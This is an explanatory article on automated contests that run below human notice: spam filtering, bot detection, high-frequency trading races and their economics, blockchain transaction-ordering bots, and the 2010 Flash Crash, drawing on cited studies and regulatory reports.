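# Machine-versus-machine contests that run below human attention

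## What a contest between machines is, and why people rarely see it

A machine-versus-machine contest is a rivalry in which programs make the moves on both sides. People own the programs, set their goals and pay for them, but nobody approves each move, and usually nobody watches. Such contests have run for decades in financial markets, email, web security and online advertising, but most people notice only their side effects.

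On an ordinary day, an email with a job offer never arrives. A visitor has to click on pictures of traffic lights before a web page opens. A share falls by one per cent and returns to its old price before anyone who owns it could have looked.

The email is probably in a junk folder, or the receiving server refused it. Spammers keep changing their messages to get past filters, and the companies that run the filters keep updating them. A filter strict enough to stop most spam will also stop some real mail. A false positive is a legitimate message, visitor or order that a detector treats as hostile, and a false negative is a hostile one that it lets through. With any given detector, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, so the job offer is missing partly because the filter is strict enough to block scams.

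The traffic lights are a test for bots. A bot is a program that acts on a network without a person directing each step. The word is neutral and covers both a search engine's program for collecting pages and a ticket tout's program for buying up concert seats. Search specialists already believe that half of all visitors to websites are bots, according to Axios' *The web's bot-versus-bot future*. AI agents, a newer kind of visitor, make the test harder to design. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that pursues a goal over many steps, often on a user's behalf, so it may be on the page because a person sent it there to book a table.

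The share price is the hardest of the three to explain, and there may be no contest behind it. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, counted price moves of more than 0.8 per cent that took less than 1.5 seconds in 100 heavily traded US shares. They found 526 in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, though a third of the 2021 total fell on a single day in January. Programs reacting to one another are a possible cause, and they did amplify the far larger crash of 6 May 2010. But Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that in at least 60 per cent of such jumps a single order accounted for the largest part of the move. Fewer than 40 per cent of the prices fully recovered within the next hundred trades. Henrichs and colleagues think it more likely that these moves occur when traders have withdrawn so many offers that the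 next order meets a gap in the remaining prices, which can happen whether people or programs withdrew them.

Harm to people outside the contest over spam, such as the person waiting for the job offer, is collateral damage. An external cost is a cost that an activity puts on others and that those responsible for the activity do not bear. It can exist even when nothing has gone wrong. For example, since February 2024, Google's *Email sender guidelines* have required everyone who sends mail to personal Gmail accounts to encrypt the connection, to keep the share of their mail that recipients report as spam below 0.3 per cent, and to set up records that let Gmail check where a message came from. A small charity that mails its members has to do this work because spammers exist, and spammers do not compensate it. If the charity gets a setting wrong and its newsletter disappears, that harm is also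 collateral damage.

### Four reasons for the invisibility

People miss these contests because the moves are too fast, there are too many of them, one side hides on purpose, or each person loses too little to complain. Not all four reasons apply to every contest.

| Contest | Too fast | Too many events | One side hides | Cost too thin to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
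| Spam | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bot detection | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Ad fraud | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Speed matters most in trading. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, studied nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from autumn 2015 and looked for races, in which several firms tried to reach the same outdated price. In the most common kind of race, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, compared market speeds with the time a chess grandmaster needs to see that her king is in checkmate, which is about 0.65 seconds. That is at least 65,000 times as long as the winning margin in those races. Speed matters least in spam, because anyone can read a spam message at leisure. Bot checks and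 the sale of an advertising slot finish while a page loads, but the campaigns behind them run for days or weeks, so an investigator can follow them.

Slowing everything down would not help much, because there are too many events for people to follow. The average share in London's FTSE 100 index had 537 races a day, or more than 50,000 across the index. Maciejewski (2026), in *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, worked through several billion packets of data from just over a year of a single Chicago futures contract. Message traffic for US share options peaked at 44.8 million messages in one second in the third quarter of 2024, according to a figure from the exchange operator Cboe cited in *The World's Fastest Matching Engine Algorithm* (2026). A person who read one message a second without sleep would need about seventeen months to read them all. Mail providers, websites and advertising exchanges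 have a milder form of the same problem, since a person could judge any one event but not all of them.

Races in trading are also hard to see because the usual records leave out the losers. Ordinary market data list standing offers, cancellations and completed trades. A firm that tried to take an outdated price and arrived too late changed none of these, so its attempt does not appear and the race looks like an ordinary trade. Aquilina and colleagues could see the races only because they obtained the exchange's complete message traffic through a statutory request. *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, reports a sample of 2.2 billion messages.

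Disguise is unnecessary in a speed race, but the other three contests depend mostly on it. Spam has to look like legitimate mail, a bot has to look like a person, and a fake audience has to look like customers. Disguise distorts the statistics, because a bot that passes the test is recorded as a human visitor. Counts of detected bots are therefore skewed, to an unknown degree, toward the clumsy ones. Defenders also have a reason to keep their tests secret, since publishing a test would show attackers how to pass it.

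People also overlook these contests because each person usually loses little. The average London race was worth about £2 to the winner. Spread over all trading outside the races, the cost came to roughly half a basis point, or 50 pence on a trade of £10,000. Few investors would notice that, and fewer would complain to a regulator, yet Aquilina and colleagues estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's share markets. Spam takes a few seconds from each recipient. Ad fraud takes part of a marketing budget, and the advertiser's customers may pay some of it through higher prices. Bot detection fits this pattern only partly, because a puzzle takes seconds but a customer who cannot get into an account at all will complain.

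When the public does notice such a contest, it is often because a defence has broken down. On 24 January 2026, Gmail's spam checks failed at a high rate for 4 hours and 53 minutes, and users saw banners on some messages warning that Gmail had not scanned them (Google, 2026). For most of these users, the banner was probably the first sign in years that anything had been scanning their mail.

A larger failure came on 18 November 2025 at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites. Its bot detector scores every request using a file that lists the traits to check. Because bot writers change tactics quickly, Cloudflare rebuilds the file every few minutes and sends it across its network. Cloudflare (2025) explained that a change in database permissions that day filled the file with duplicate entries. The file grew past a limit of 200 traits (about 60 were in use),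 and the software that routes traffic crashed. Visitors to Cloudflare's customers saw error pages for about three hours, and Turnstile, its check for human visitors, would not load. On an older version of the system, every visitor got a score of zero, so sites that blocked bots turned away many real people.

No attacker was involved, but the contest with bots still shaped the accident, because Cloudflare sends the file everywhere so fast in order to keep up with them. The company's own engineers could not see what was happening either. Each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and the team at first suspected a huge attack.

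### Why rivals overspend

An arms race is a contest in which each side's improvement gives the other a reason to improve, so spending can rise while neither gains. In *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, Aldridge (2026) describes an arms race between two trading firms. If both stay slow, both keep their profits. If only one buys faster equipment, it takes the other's outdated offers. So both pay for faster equipment, and competition removes the gain.

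Something like this seems to have happened on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) measured the delay between the first and second steps of one kind of arbitrage (profiting from price differences). For one main type of this trading, the most common delay fell from 70–80 thousandths of a second to under 10, and the profit on each sequence of trades also fell. The paper proposes stiffer competition as the explanation, but allows that some traders may have found strategies that need no waiting.

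The standard way to measure the waste is a model by the economist Gordon Tullock, which Corchón's *The theory of contests* sets out in a general form. Several rivals want a prize worth V. Each chooses how much to spend, and nobody gets the money back. A rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, as in a raffle where everyone decides how many tickets to buy.

Call one rival's spending x and the total X. The rival expects to gain V·x/X and pays x. One more pound raises its chance of winning by (X − x)/X², so it keeps adding pounds until V(X − x)/X² has fallen to 1, the point at which the next pound brings back exactly a pound. If there are n equal rivals, each spends X/n. Putting that into the condition gives

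X = V(n − 1)/n.

With two rivals and a prize of 100, total spending is 50. Each rival spends 25, wins half the time, and comes out 25 ahead on average. With five rivals, total spending is 80. Each spends 16, wins one time in five, and comes out 4 ahead on average. As more rivals join, total spending approaches the full value of the prize.

The rivals would all do better by agreeing to spend almost nothing, since somebody would still win the 100. But each would gain by cheating, so even sensible rivals end up spending the money. If two rivals agree to spend 1 each, each expects to be 49 ahead. One of them can then quietly spend 9, win nine times in ten, and expect to be 81 ahead.

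Real contests differ from the model in several ways, starting with the fact that rivals are seldom equal. Suppose that getting a message through is worth 25 to a spammer and keeping it out is worth 100 to a mail provider. Two rivals who value the prize at V₁ and V₂ spend V₁V₂/(V₁ + V₂) in total, which here is 20. The provider spends 16, the spammer spends 4, and the spammer wins one time in five. Rivals spend less in total on lopsided contests than on close ones. If getting through were also worth 100 to the spammer, the total would rise from 20 to 50.

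The raffle rule is a simplification as well. Corchón includes a version in which spending counts for less and luck for more, and total spending falls. In a speed race, spending counts for more and luck for less. In London, the message that arrived first lost to a later one only about 4 per cent of the time. The model also assumes that rivals judge their chances correctly. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Sekeris, 2025) shows that rivals who overrate the effect of their own spending can together spend more than the prize is worth. Overconfidence also draws in more entrants, but it reduces rivals' spending when it is very high relative to their number.

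A more serious problem is that the formula treats all the spending as waste, although some contests leave something useful behind. Corchón separates fights over a monopoly, which a planner would stop, from contests such as research and development, which a planner might subsidise. Machine contests fall between the two. Aldridge reviews early evidence that algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, which benefits investors, but the same industry then spent heavily on being a few millionths of a second faster. The formula also understates the loss because it counts only what the rivals spend. It leaves out the charity's work on its mail settings and the error pages of November 2025.

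### Competitors, offenders and accidents

Trading firms in a speed race compete legally and openly under an exchange's rules. The exchange or a regulator can change those rules and expect the firms to comply. The raffle model fits such contests best, because society gains little from one firm getting the £2 rather than the other.

Spam, bot detection and ad fraud mostly set a defender against an offender. It matters a good deal who wins these contests, and a truce in which both sides spend nothing would not solve the problem, because the defender would be giving the offender what it wants. New rules do not restrain a side that was already breaking the old ones, but a defender can make the offence more expensive or less profitable. Sometimes the two sides dispute who the offender is. Axios reported that Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of ignoring website owners' attempts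 to keep out its page-collecting bots, and that Perplexity replied that the visitors were AI agents helping individual users. A site that blocks such a visitor has either caught an intruder, on Cloudflare's account, or produced a false positive by turning away somebody's assistant, on Perplexity's.

Other clashes arise between two programs with harmless instructions, with no offender and no prize. Each program treats the other's output as something to correct or respond to. Maintenance bots on Wikipedia can undo each other's edits this way, and two shops' pricing programs can push each other's prices to absurd levels. The owners may never have heard of one another. A company that knows it has a rival or an attacker pays people to look for trouble, but here neither owner knows there is anything to look for, so the clash can go on for a long time.

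## The race for speed in electronic markets

Most shares now trade through an order book, an exchange's list of standing offers to buy and sell, ranked by price and then by time of arrival. Anyone who wants to trade at once accepts the best offer on the list. The bid-ask spread is the gap between the highest price at which somebody will buy and the lowest at which somebody will sell. An investor who trades at once pays half the spread, measured from the middle price, to whoever posted the offer.

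In the early 2000s, people on trading floors and at trading desks still posted most offers and matched most buyers with sellers. Programs now do this work, and the fastest, which belong to high-frequency trading firms, react within millionths of a second or less.

### One race, step by step

Suppose the best offer to buy a London share is 999 pence and the best offer to sell is 1,001. Then the price of a futures contract jumps in Chicago. The contract is on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. London shares tend to follow, so this one is now worth about 1,004 pence, and the offer to sell at 1,001 is out of date. Several trading firms pay for the fastest links between the two cities, and their programs receive the news at almost the same moment.

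The firm that posted the offer sends a message to cancel it. Its rivals send orders to buy at 1,001, usually with an instruction to drop the order if it cannot trade immediately. The messages reach the edge of the exchange's network within millionths of a second of one another. Gateway computers check them, a sequencer puts them in a single queue, and the matching engine, the program that maintains the order book, processes them one at a time.

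If a buy order is at the front of the line, its sender pays 1,001 pence for something worth 1,004. The cancellation and the remaining buy orders then fail because the offer has gone. If the cancellation is at the front, all the buy orders fail and nobody makes a profit. The winning buyer profits by reaching an outdated price first, after news that all fast traders saw at the same moment. This is latency arbitrage, which traders call sniping.

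Races have many triggers besides news from Chicago. The same US share trades on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, so a price change on one can leave outdated offers on the others. To reach those offers first, firms have built microwave links, moved their trading rules from software into hardware, and rented space on exchange rooftops. Aquilina and colleagues cite an April 2021 report of dedicated satellite links between North America, Europe and Asia.

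### Why a prize exists even at equal speed

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argued that the design of exchanges lets some traders profit even when everybody learns the same thing at the same time, whereas in older theories of markets traders profit by knowing something that others do not. An exchange that runs continuously and handles messages one by one has to put somebody first, and whoever is first gets the outdated price.

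The model has N equally fast trading firms. One of them posts an offer to buy and an offer to sell, and the others wait for a chance to snipe. Ordinary investors arrive at rate λ₁, and each one's trade earns the posting firm half the spread, s/2. Traders with private information take offers at rate λ₂, just before the price moves against the posting firm. Public news arrives at rate λ₃, changes the share's value and starts a race. The posting firm loses L on average when somebody takes an offer that has become wrong.

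Each firm is equally likely to be first in line, so the posting firm saves its offer in one race out of N and loses in the rest. Each sniper wins one race out of N. If posting paid better than sniping, snipers would start posting, and the reverse. In equilibrium the two must therefore earn the same:

λ₁·s/2 − λ₂L − λ₃L(N − 1)/N = λ₃L/N.

Moving the losses to the right-hand side gives

λ₁·s/2 = (λ₂ + λ₃)L.

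The zero-profit condition sets the spread at which a slow firm that posts offers and loses every race would break even. A fast firm that posts offers at this spread earns slightly more, and the difference equals what it could have earned as a sniper.

Suppose, for illustration, that an hour brings 100 investors, 10 trades on private information and 10 pieces of public news, and that the share's value moves by 6 pence with each private-information trade or piece of news. If each investor pays half the spread, h, then an outdated offer loses 6 − h when someone trades against it. Setting the investors' payments equal to the losses on 20 such offers gives 100h = 20(6 − h), so h is 1 penny. The investors pay 100 pence in total. Traders with private information collect 50 pence, and fast firms race for the other 50. With five fast firms, each expects to make 10 pence an hour, whether it posts offers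 or snipes outdated ones.

The condition does not depend on how fast the firms are. If all five halve their reaction times, each still wins one race in five, and the prize is still 50 pence. But in the model, if only one firm becomes even slightly faster, it wins every race, so the others have to follow. This incentive is stronger than in the Tullock raffle, where spending a little more only slightly improves the chance of winning.

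### What the London messages showed

Aquilina and colleagues could measure real races, including the losers, because the exchange sends an error notice to the owner of every failed order or cancellation. They counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The messages also had to arrive too close together for the second sender to have been reacting to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 millionths of a second to answer a message, and the fastest firms needed another 29 millionths to respond to that answer. The researchers capped the allowed gap between messages at 500 millionths of a second.

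The researchers found 537 races a day in the average FTSE 100 share, far more than chance can explain. If messages had arrived at random, only one or two pairs a day would have come within 200 millionths of a second of each other. The races in the average share lasted a total of 0.043 seconds in an eight-and-a-half-hour trading day, yet races accounted for about 22 per cent of FTSE 100 trading volume.

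The average race in these shares was worth £1.95. At 537 races a day, that comes to about £1,047 per share per day, or roughly £260,000 over a year of 250 trading days. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the total for the whole UK share market at about £60 million a year. In about a fifth of races, the winner had a loss one second later, typically because the price had moved too little to cover the half of the spread that the winner had paid.

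Six firms won 82 per cent of the races. They also made most of the losing attempts, as one would expect when a few firms are about equally fast and luck decides who wins. Four of the six were mainly snipers. They took 57 per cent of the offers that were taken in races but had posted only 11 per cent of them. Firms outside the top six had posted 58 per cent, and they seldom tried to cancel their outdated offers in time.

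Firms that post offers lose an average of about 1.8 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) of the amount traded in races, but earn about 0.2 basis points outside them. They have to recover what they lose through wider spreads, so investors who never take part in a race help to cover those losses. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending latency arbitrage would cut the cost of immediate trades by about 17 per cent.

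All these results depend on how close together two messages must be to count as racing. The table gives the researchers' main estimates and three alternatives. Its last three columns cover the 350 largest UK companies.

| Longest gap between messages | Races per day in a FTSE 100 share | Share of volume in races | Race profits, in basis points of all trading | Saving in trading costs without races |
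|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 millionths of a second | 297 | 10% | 0.20 | 7% |
| Main method (about 200) | 537 | 21% | 0.42 | 17% |
| 500 millionths | 720 | 35% | 0.60 | 28% |
| 3,000 millionths | 800 | 44% | 0.74 | 42% |

The longest window includes slower firms that may still be competing for the same prices, but it makes races harder to distinguish from reactions to earlier trades. Even the shortest window yields nearly 300 races a day.

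The worldwide figure of about $5 billion a year is much less certain. The researchers applied London's rate of race profits to the volume of share trading elsewhere, assuming that other countries' markets work as London's did in 2015. This gave $4.8 billion for 2018, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on the definition of a race. US trading is spread over many more venues, which could create more races. The estimate also leaves out futures, bonds, currencies and options.

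### The case for fast trading

Bill Harts, who ran a lobby group for high-frequency traders, called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth". Michael Lewis, whose book *Flash Boys* made the subject famous in 2014, said the market was "rigged". Aquilina and colleagues see some truth in both views. A household saving for retirement can ignore a cost of half a basis point, but large investors pay it on very large sums, and a small number of firms collect most of the proceeds.

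Defenders of high-frequency trading point out that trading became much cheaper when computers replaced people on trading floors. Programs that post offers compete with one another, which narrows spreads. High-frequency traders also bring news from one market to another. After the jump in Chicago, a sniper who buys the cheap shares in London corrects the price there. Without such traders, an investor could sell at 1,001 pence, unaware that the share was worth more.

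Automation has lowered trading costs, but Aquilina and colleagues cite research that places most of the fall between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms competed over millionths of a second. The argument that faster trading gets news into prices sooner has a similar weakness, because the firms in a race are all reacting to the same news. In the most common kind of race, if the winner had stayed out, the next firm would have corrected the price 5 to 10 millionths of a second later, a delay that investors would be unlikely to notice.

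A better defence of sniping is that its profits help pay for systems that also post good offers. That may be true of the two firms among London's top six that did a lot of both, but it is less convincing for the other four, which mostly took other firms' offers.

### Batch auctions and speed bumps

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then match them all at a single price. Orders that arrived in the same tenth of a second would count as simultaneous.

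The change weakens the race in two ways. First, a lead of 5 millionths of a second helps only if the news arrives in the last 5 millionths of a second of an interval, which is one twenty-thousandth of the time. If the news arrives earlier, the firm with the outdated offer has time to cancel it. Second, if the offer is still there at the auction, the snipers have to outbid each other. Several firms that all know the share is worth 1,004 pence will push the price up to 1,004, and the seller loses nothing.

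The posting firm then no longer loses money on public news, so the condition for the spread becomes λ₁·s/2 = λ₂L. In the invented example, half the spread falls from 1 penny to about 0.55 pence. Traders with private information still make money, because nobody is competing with them to trade on it.

In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim added that batching should make very brief crashes less likely, because firms would post larger offers if they did not fear snipers. This prediction is theoretical, but it fits the suggestion that many such price jumps occur when an order meets a gap in the remaining offers.

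A speed bump is a smaller change, a deliberate delay that the exchange adds to messages. Delaying every message equally does little, since the fastest firm is still first in line. An asymmetric speed bump delays only orders that would take an existing offer and lets cancellations through at once. If the delay is longer than the speed gap between firms, the owner of an outdated offer can always cancel in time.

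In 2017, the Chicago Stock Exchange, which was small and had little to lose by giving up the speed race, proposed an asymmetric speed bump. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) describes it as the only exchange proposal that would have dealt with latency arbitrage comprehensively. Larger exchanges opposed it, and the owner of the New York Stock Exchange then bought the Chicago exchange and withdrew the proposal in 2018. The newcomer IEX and the small exchange BYX introduced or proposed designs that addressed only some forms of latency arbitrage. In 2019, the exchange EDGA, ICE Futures and the London Metal Exchange also put forward speed bumps. No large US stock exchange had embraced batch auctions by the time the paper was published.

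### Why exchanges may prefer the race

Exchanges make money from the race by selling fast data feeds and space for trading firms' computers next to their own. Rival exchanges cannot undercut those prices because, for example, only Nasdaq can sell space beside Nasdaq's machines. US exchanges earn very little from trading itself, on average about a hundredth of a cent per share from each side of a trade.

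Budish, Lee and Shim estimate that the three main US exchange groups earned between $675 million and $790 million from selling speed in 2015. They extrapolate to between $1.3 billion and $1.5 billion for 2022 by assuming growth of 10 per cent a year, which is below the rates they found in the parts of the business with better data. Trading firms still keep most of the sniping profits. In their model, with three exchanges and six fast firms, exchanges can capture at most 30 per cent of those profits.

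If only one exchange switched to batch auctions, it would do well at first, because it could offer narrower spreads and US rules make it easy for orders to go wherever the price is best. It could even charge a higher trading fee and still be the cheapest place to trade. But rivals could then copy the design, and competition would push the fee back to almost nothing. By then all the exchanges would have lost their income from selling speed. The exchanges face a prisoner's dilemma in which they gain by cooperating and investors lose. If they expect rivals to copy them quickly, each does better by not switching.

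This theory is one possible explanation of why exchanges hold back. Getting a new exchange approved is also expensive. IEX reportedly raised more than $100 million before its approval in 2016. Brokers do not always send orders to the cheapest place, so the real advantage of going first may be smaller than in the model.

If the theory is right, regulators could end the race without ordering every exchange to adopt batch auctions. Budish, Lee and Shim suggest giving the first exchange to adopt them a period in which nobody may copy it. They roughly estimate that one or two years might be enough. Mary Jo White, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said in 2014 that she was wary of rules that prescribed a trading speed but open to exchanges trying batch auctions themselves, though exchanges have little reason to try them if they would lose money by doing so.

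### Bidding for first place on a blockchain

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together. On Ethereum, one of the largest, some exchanges are programs that run on the blockchain. Ethereum adds transactions in blocks, which appeared about every 15 seconds in 2019, so trading there already happened in batches. But the transactions in a block run one after another, and each can change the price for the next, so being first in the block is still valuable. Trading in batches ends the race only if everyone in a batch also trades at the same price.

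On Ethereum, firms could pay to have their transactions processed first, because the operators who assembled the blocks, then called miners, usually put the transactions with the highest fees first. Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues recorded the resulting bidding in *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019). As in London, the public record left out most of the failed attempts, because each new bid replaced the old one and only the last version could enter a block. The researchers instead collected nine months of bids from their own monitoring computers around the world.

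One auction began on 15 November 2018, after somebody offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market price, probably by mistake. A bot could buy the token at the normal price, sell it to this person in the same transaction, and gain about 0.79 ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth $267. Two bots competed for the trade, one sending 42 bids in 13.4 seconds and the other 43 in 12.1 seconds. The contest was effectively over within five seconds of the first bid. The winner paid a fee of about $5, and the loser paid roughly $1.50 because Ethereum charges for the computing used by even a failed transaction.

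The bots kept bidding for another eight seconds. By the end, a winner using the same amount of computing would have paid about 1 ether in fees for a prize of 0.79 ether. This was not necessarily a programming error, because paying more than the prize is worth can lose less money than a failed bid. If the last bidder had stopped at its previous bid and lost, it would have owed about 0.26 ether for the failed attempt. By bidding again and winning, it would have lost only about 0.21 ether.

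Most auctions did not go that far. Daian and colleagues found that many opportunities had only one bidder. Across nearly 139,000 transactions, the median bot had 65 per cent of its revenue left after paying its fee. The researchers suspect that rival bots learned to raise bids in small steps, which kept fees low without an agreement between their owners. The simplest kind of arbitrage had earned bots at least $6 million by the time of the study.

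Some of that money came from people who had typed a wrong number. Several left public messages on the page of the most profitable bot, asking for their money back. One wrote that they were a single parent who hated their job. The researchers could not check these stories, but they found that the bot often profited from typing errors.

The research also contributed to the competition between bots. Daian and colleagues published an early warning about such bots in 2017, and most of the profitable ones joined the competition soon afterwards. The researchers later released a tool that reduced the fees a bot had to pay for a given bid, and soon no bot could compete without it.

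### Flooding a network with attempts

Many newer blockchain networks protect customers by keeping pending transactions private, so that bots cannot see an order and jump ahead of it. This also prevents bots from seeing where a profit is about to appear. Because fees on these networks are very low, bots send a stream of small programs that check prices on many exchanges and trade only if they find a price difference, instead of bidding for one place in line.

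Almost all of these attempts fail. Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling*, published in June 2025, examined a bot on Base, a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum. (MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit available from controlling the order of transactions.) In one successful trade, the bot made $0.12 and paid $0.02 in fees. For every success, it sent about 350 transactions that found no profitable trade. Together these used about 130 million units of gas, the measure of computing work on these networks, while the trade itself could have needed as little as 200,000.

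The failed attempts used much of the network's capacity. Across a million blocks in February 2025, such bots used about 56 per cent of the gas on Base and paid 14 per cent of the fees. On OP Mainnet, a similar network, they used about 57 per cent of the gas and paid 9 per cent of the fees. Two operators produced more than 80 per cent of this traffic on Base.

Adding capacity did not help for long. In November 2024, Base processed 15 million units of gas a second, of which bots used about 3 million. Over the next four months, its operators added another 11 million, but bots took nearly all of the increase, and the amount left for everyone else stayed at about 12 million. Other users paid higher fees because of the bots, and every computer that checks the network's transactions had to run the bots' failed attempts too.

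Flashbots counted a transaction as spam if it checked exchange prices at least four times and moved no tokens. A bot could escape that definition by moving a token or two, and the count leaves out some other kinds of arbitrage. Flashbots also develops auctions to solve the problem, so it has an interest in showing that the problem is large. Category Labs' *Blockspace Under Pressure* puts spam lower, at around a quarter of block gas throughout 2025 on both Base and Arbitrum, another low-cost network. The two figures cover different periods, and Flashbots itself found that capacity for other users began to grow again after February, when speculative trading had cooled.

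Flashbots proposes letting bots see pending transactions inside protected hardware, which would stop them from leaking the information or jumping ahead of customers. The bots would then bid openly for the place right after a profitable transaction. Unlike a batch auction for shares, this would preserve the profit they compete for, but they would pay the network for it and no longer need to send hundreds of failed attempts. It would also slow the network slightly, because a block could not close until the auction had finished.

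## Sudden crashes when trading programs react to one another

A crash can start when one trading program's sale gives other programs a reason to sell too. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices, already more than 4 per cent below the previous day's close, fell another 5 to 6 per cent in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. People called it the Flash Crash, and they now use the term for any steep price fall that happens and largely reverses within minutes or less.

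Two US regulators investigated the crash: the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. Their staffs published a joint report that autumn, and MarketWatch printed an edited version of the report's summary in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Investors were already nervous about Greece's debts. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index that trades only electronically and was then worth roughly $55,000. Early that morning, standing offers to buy E-minis totaled nearly $6 billion. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, they had fallen to $2.65 billion.

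At 2:32, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in the shares it owned. Its program was set to keep sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined orders entered by hand with programs that also factored in price and time, and had taken more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts.

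At first, other traders absorbed the sales. High-frequency traders bought about 3,300 contracts more than they sold. Arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold shares, or units of a fund that tracks the S&P 500. This spread the selling from Chicago's futures market to the stock exchanges. But high-frequency traders seldom hold more than three or four thousand contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000, so they were now competing for buyers with the fund's selling program. The E-mini's price fell by about 3 per cent in those four minutes.

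Then the fast traders began passing contracts among themselves. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 E-minis, 49 per cent of all the volume, but ended with only about 200 more than they started with. The investigators called this the "hot potato" effect. The price dropped another 1.7 per cent during those 15 seconds, and offers to buy shrank to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level.

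At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased somewhat, and more buyers appeared. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The fund's program kept selling as the price rose, until about 2:51.

The worst disruption to individual shares came after about 2:45, when many firms' trading systems stopped automatically because prices had moved beyond preset limits. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and whether there had been a disaster they had not yet heard about. Some firms resumed trading but offered worse prices or smaller quantities. Others tried to trade by hand but could not keep up with almost ten times the usual volume, and a significant number left the market altogether.

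Sell orders kept arriving, many from small investors. Some were stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell automatically if a price falls to a chosen level. With the usual buyers gone, these orders were matched with stub quotes, which are placeholder offers at unrealistic prices such as a penny or $100,000. Market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, posted them only because a rule required them to always quote both prices. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels.

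The exchanges cancelled those trades after the market closed. Because the cut-off was 60 per cent, an investor whose stop-loss order had sold a share for half its earlier price had to accept the loss, even if the share recovered a few minutes later. In stock-index futures, by contrast, no trades were cancelled or even disputed, according to CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange.

When the Chicago exchange paused trading, buyers and sellers stopped together and came back together. The trading firms' own pauses had the opposite effect, because a firm that switched off its program protected itself but left one fewer buyer for other people's sell orders.

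### How trading volume fed the selling

Selling a fixed share of trading volume is usually a sensible way to unload a large holding. If many people are trading, there are probably many buyers, and the seller can sell faster without pushing the price down. On 6 May, however, much of the volume came from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly, and the fund's program sped up as though new buyers had arrived.

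A simplified calculation shows when this becomes dangerous. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to m contracts of trading in total, counting the original sale and all the resales. The program will then sell another 0.09m contracts in the next minute for each one it sold. If m is 5, an initial sale of 1,000 contracts leads to another 450 a minute later, then about 200, and so on. The sales shrink each minute and total about 1,800 contracts.

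If m is above 1/0.09, or about 11, each round is larger than the one before, until the program runs out of contracts or something interrupts it. In a real market, m changes from moment to moment and other people's trading also counts towards the volume. But a rule that has worked for years can become unstable simply because other programs start passing contracts around faster.

### The dispute over the causes

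CME Group (2010) objected to the focus on a single order. The fund's 75,000 contracts were 1.3 per cent of the E-mini volume that day. The fund made less than 5 per cent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and it sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. CME added that the order was legitimate and that other traders did not know its full size.

These figures are compatible with the staff report, but net sales are a better measure of pressure on the price than volume, which counts a contract again each time somebody resells it. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were reducing their holdings sold over 80,000 contracts more than they bought, while investors who were adding to theirs bought only about 50,000 net, leaving a gap of some 30,000. The fund's program sold about 35,000 in the same period, enough to account for the whole gap, although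 buyers might also have bought less if it had not pushed the price down. The fund's share of sales in the last few minutes was small, probably because its program followed the previous minute's volume while current volume was climbing fast.

The fast traders' contribution is harder to determine. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used confidential records that linked every E-mini trade to the accounts on both sides. They classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders because these traded the most and held very little at any moment. They compared the day of the crash with the three days before it. On all four days, the group's combined holdings rarely went beyond 4,000 contracts in either direction, and a reader could not pick out 6 May from the charts without the dates and prices. In the journal version, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) also conclude that these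 traders' pattern did not change as prices fell.

High-frequency traders could still make a crash worse by selling to the last buyers at a price just before it falls. Suppose offers to buy only 100 contracts remain at 1,000.00, and the next-best offers are at 999.75. A fast trader who expects the price to drop can sell to those last buyers and immediately offer to buy at 999.75. If the selling continues, the trader buys the 100 contracts back for $1,250 less. On the three calmer days, high-frequency traders accounted for 34 per cent of all buying from existing sell offers, but 58 per cent of such buying in the last 100 contracts before a price rise. They sold in much the same way before price falls.

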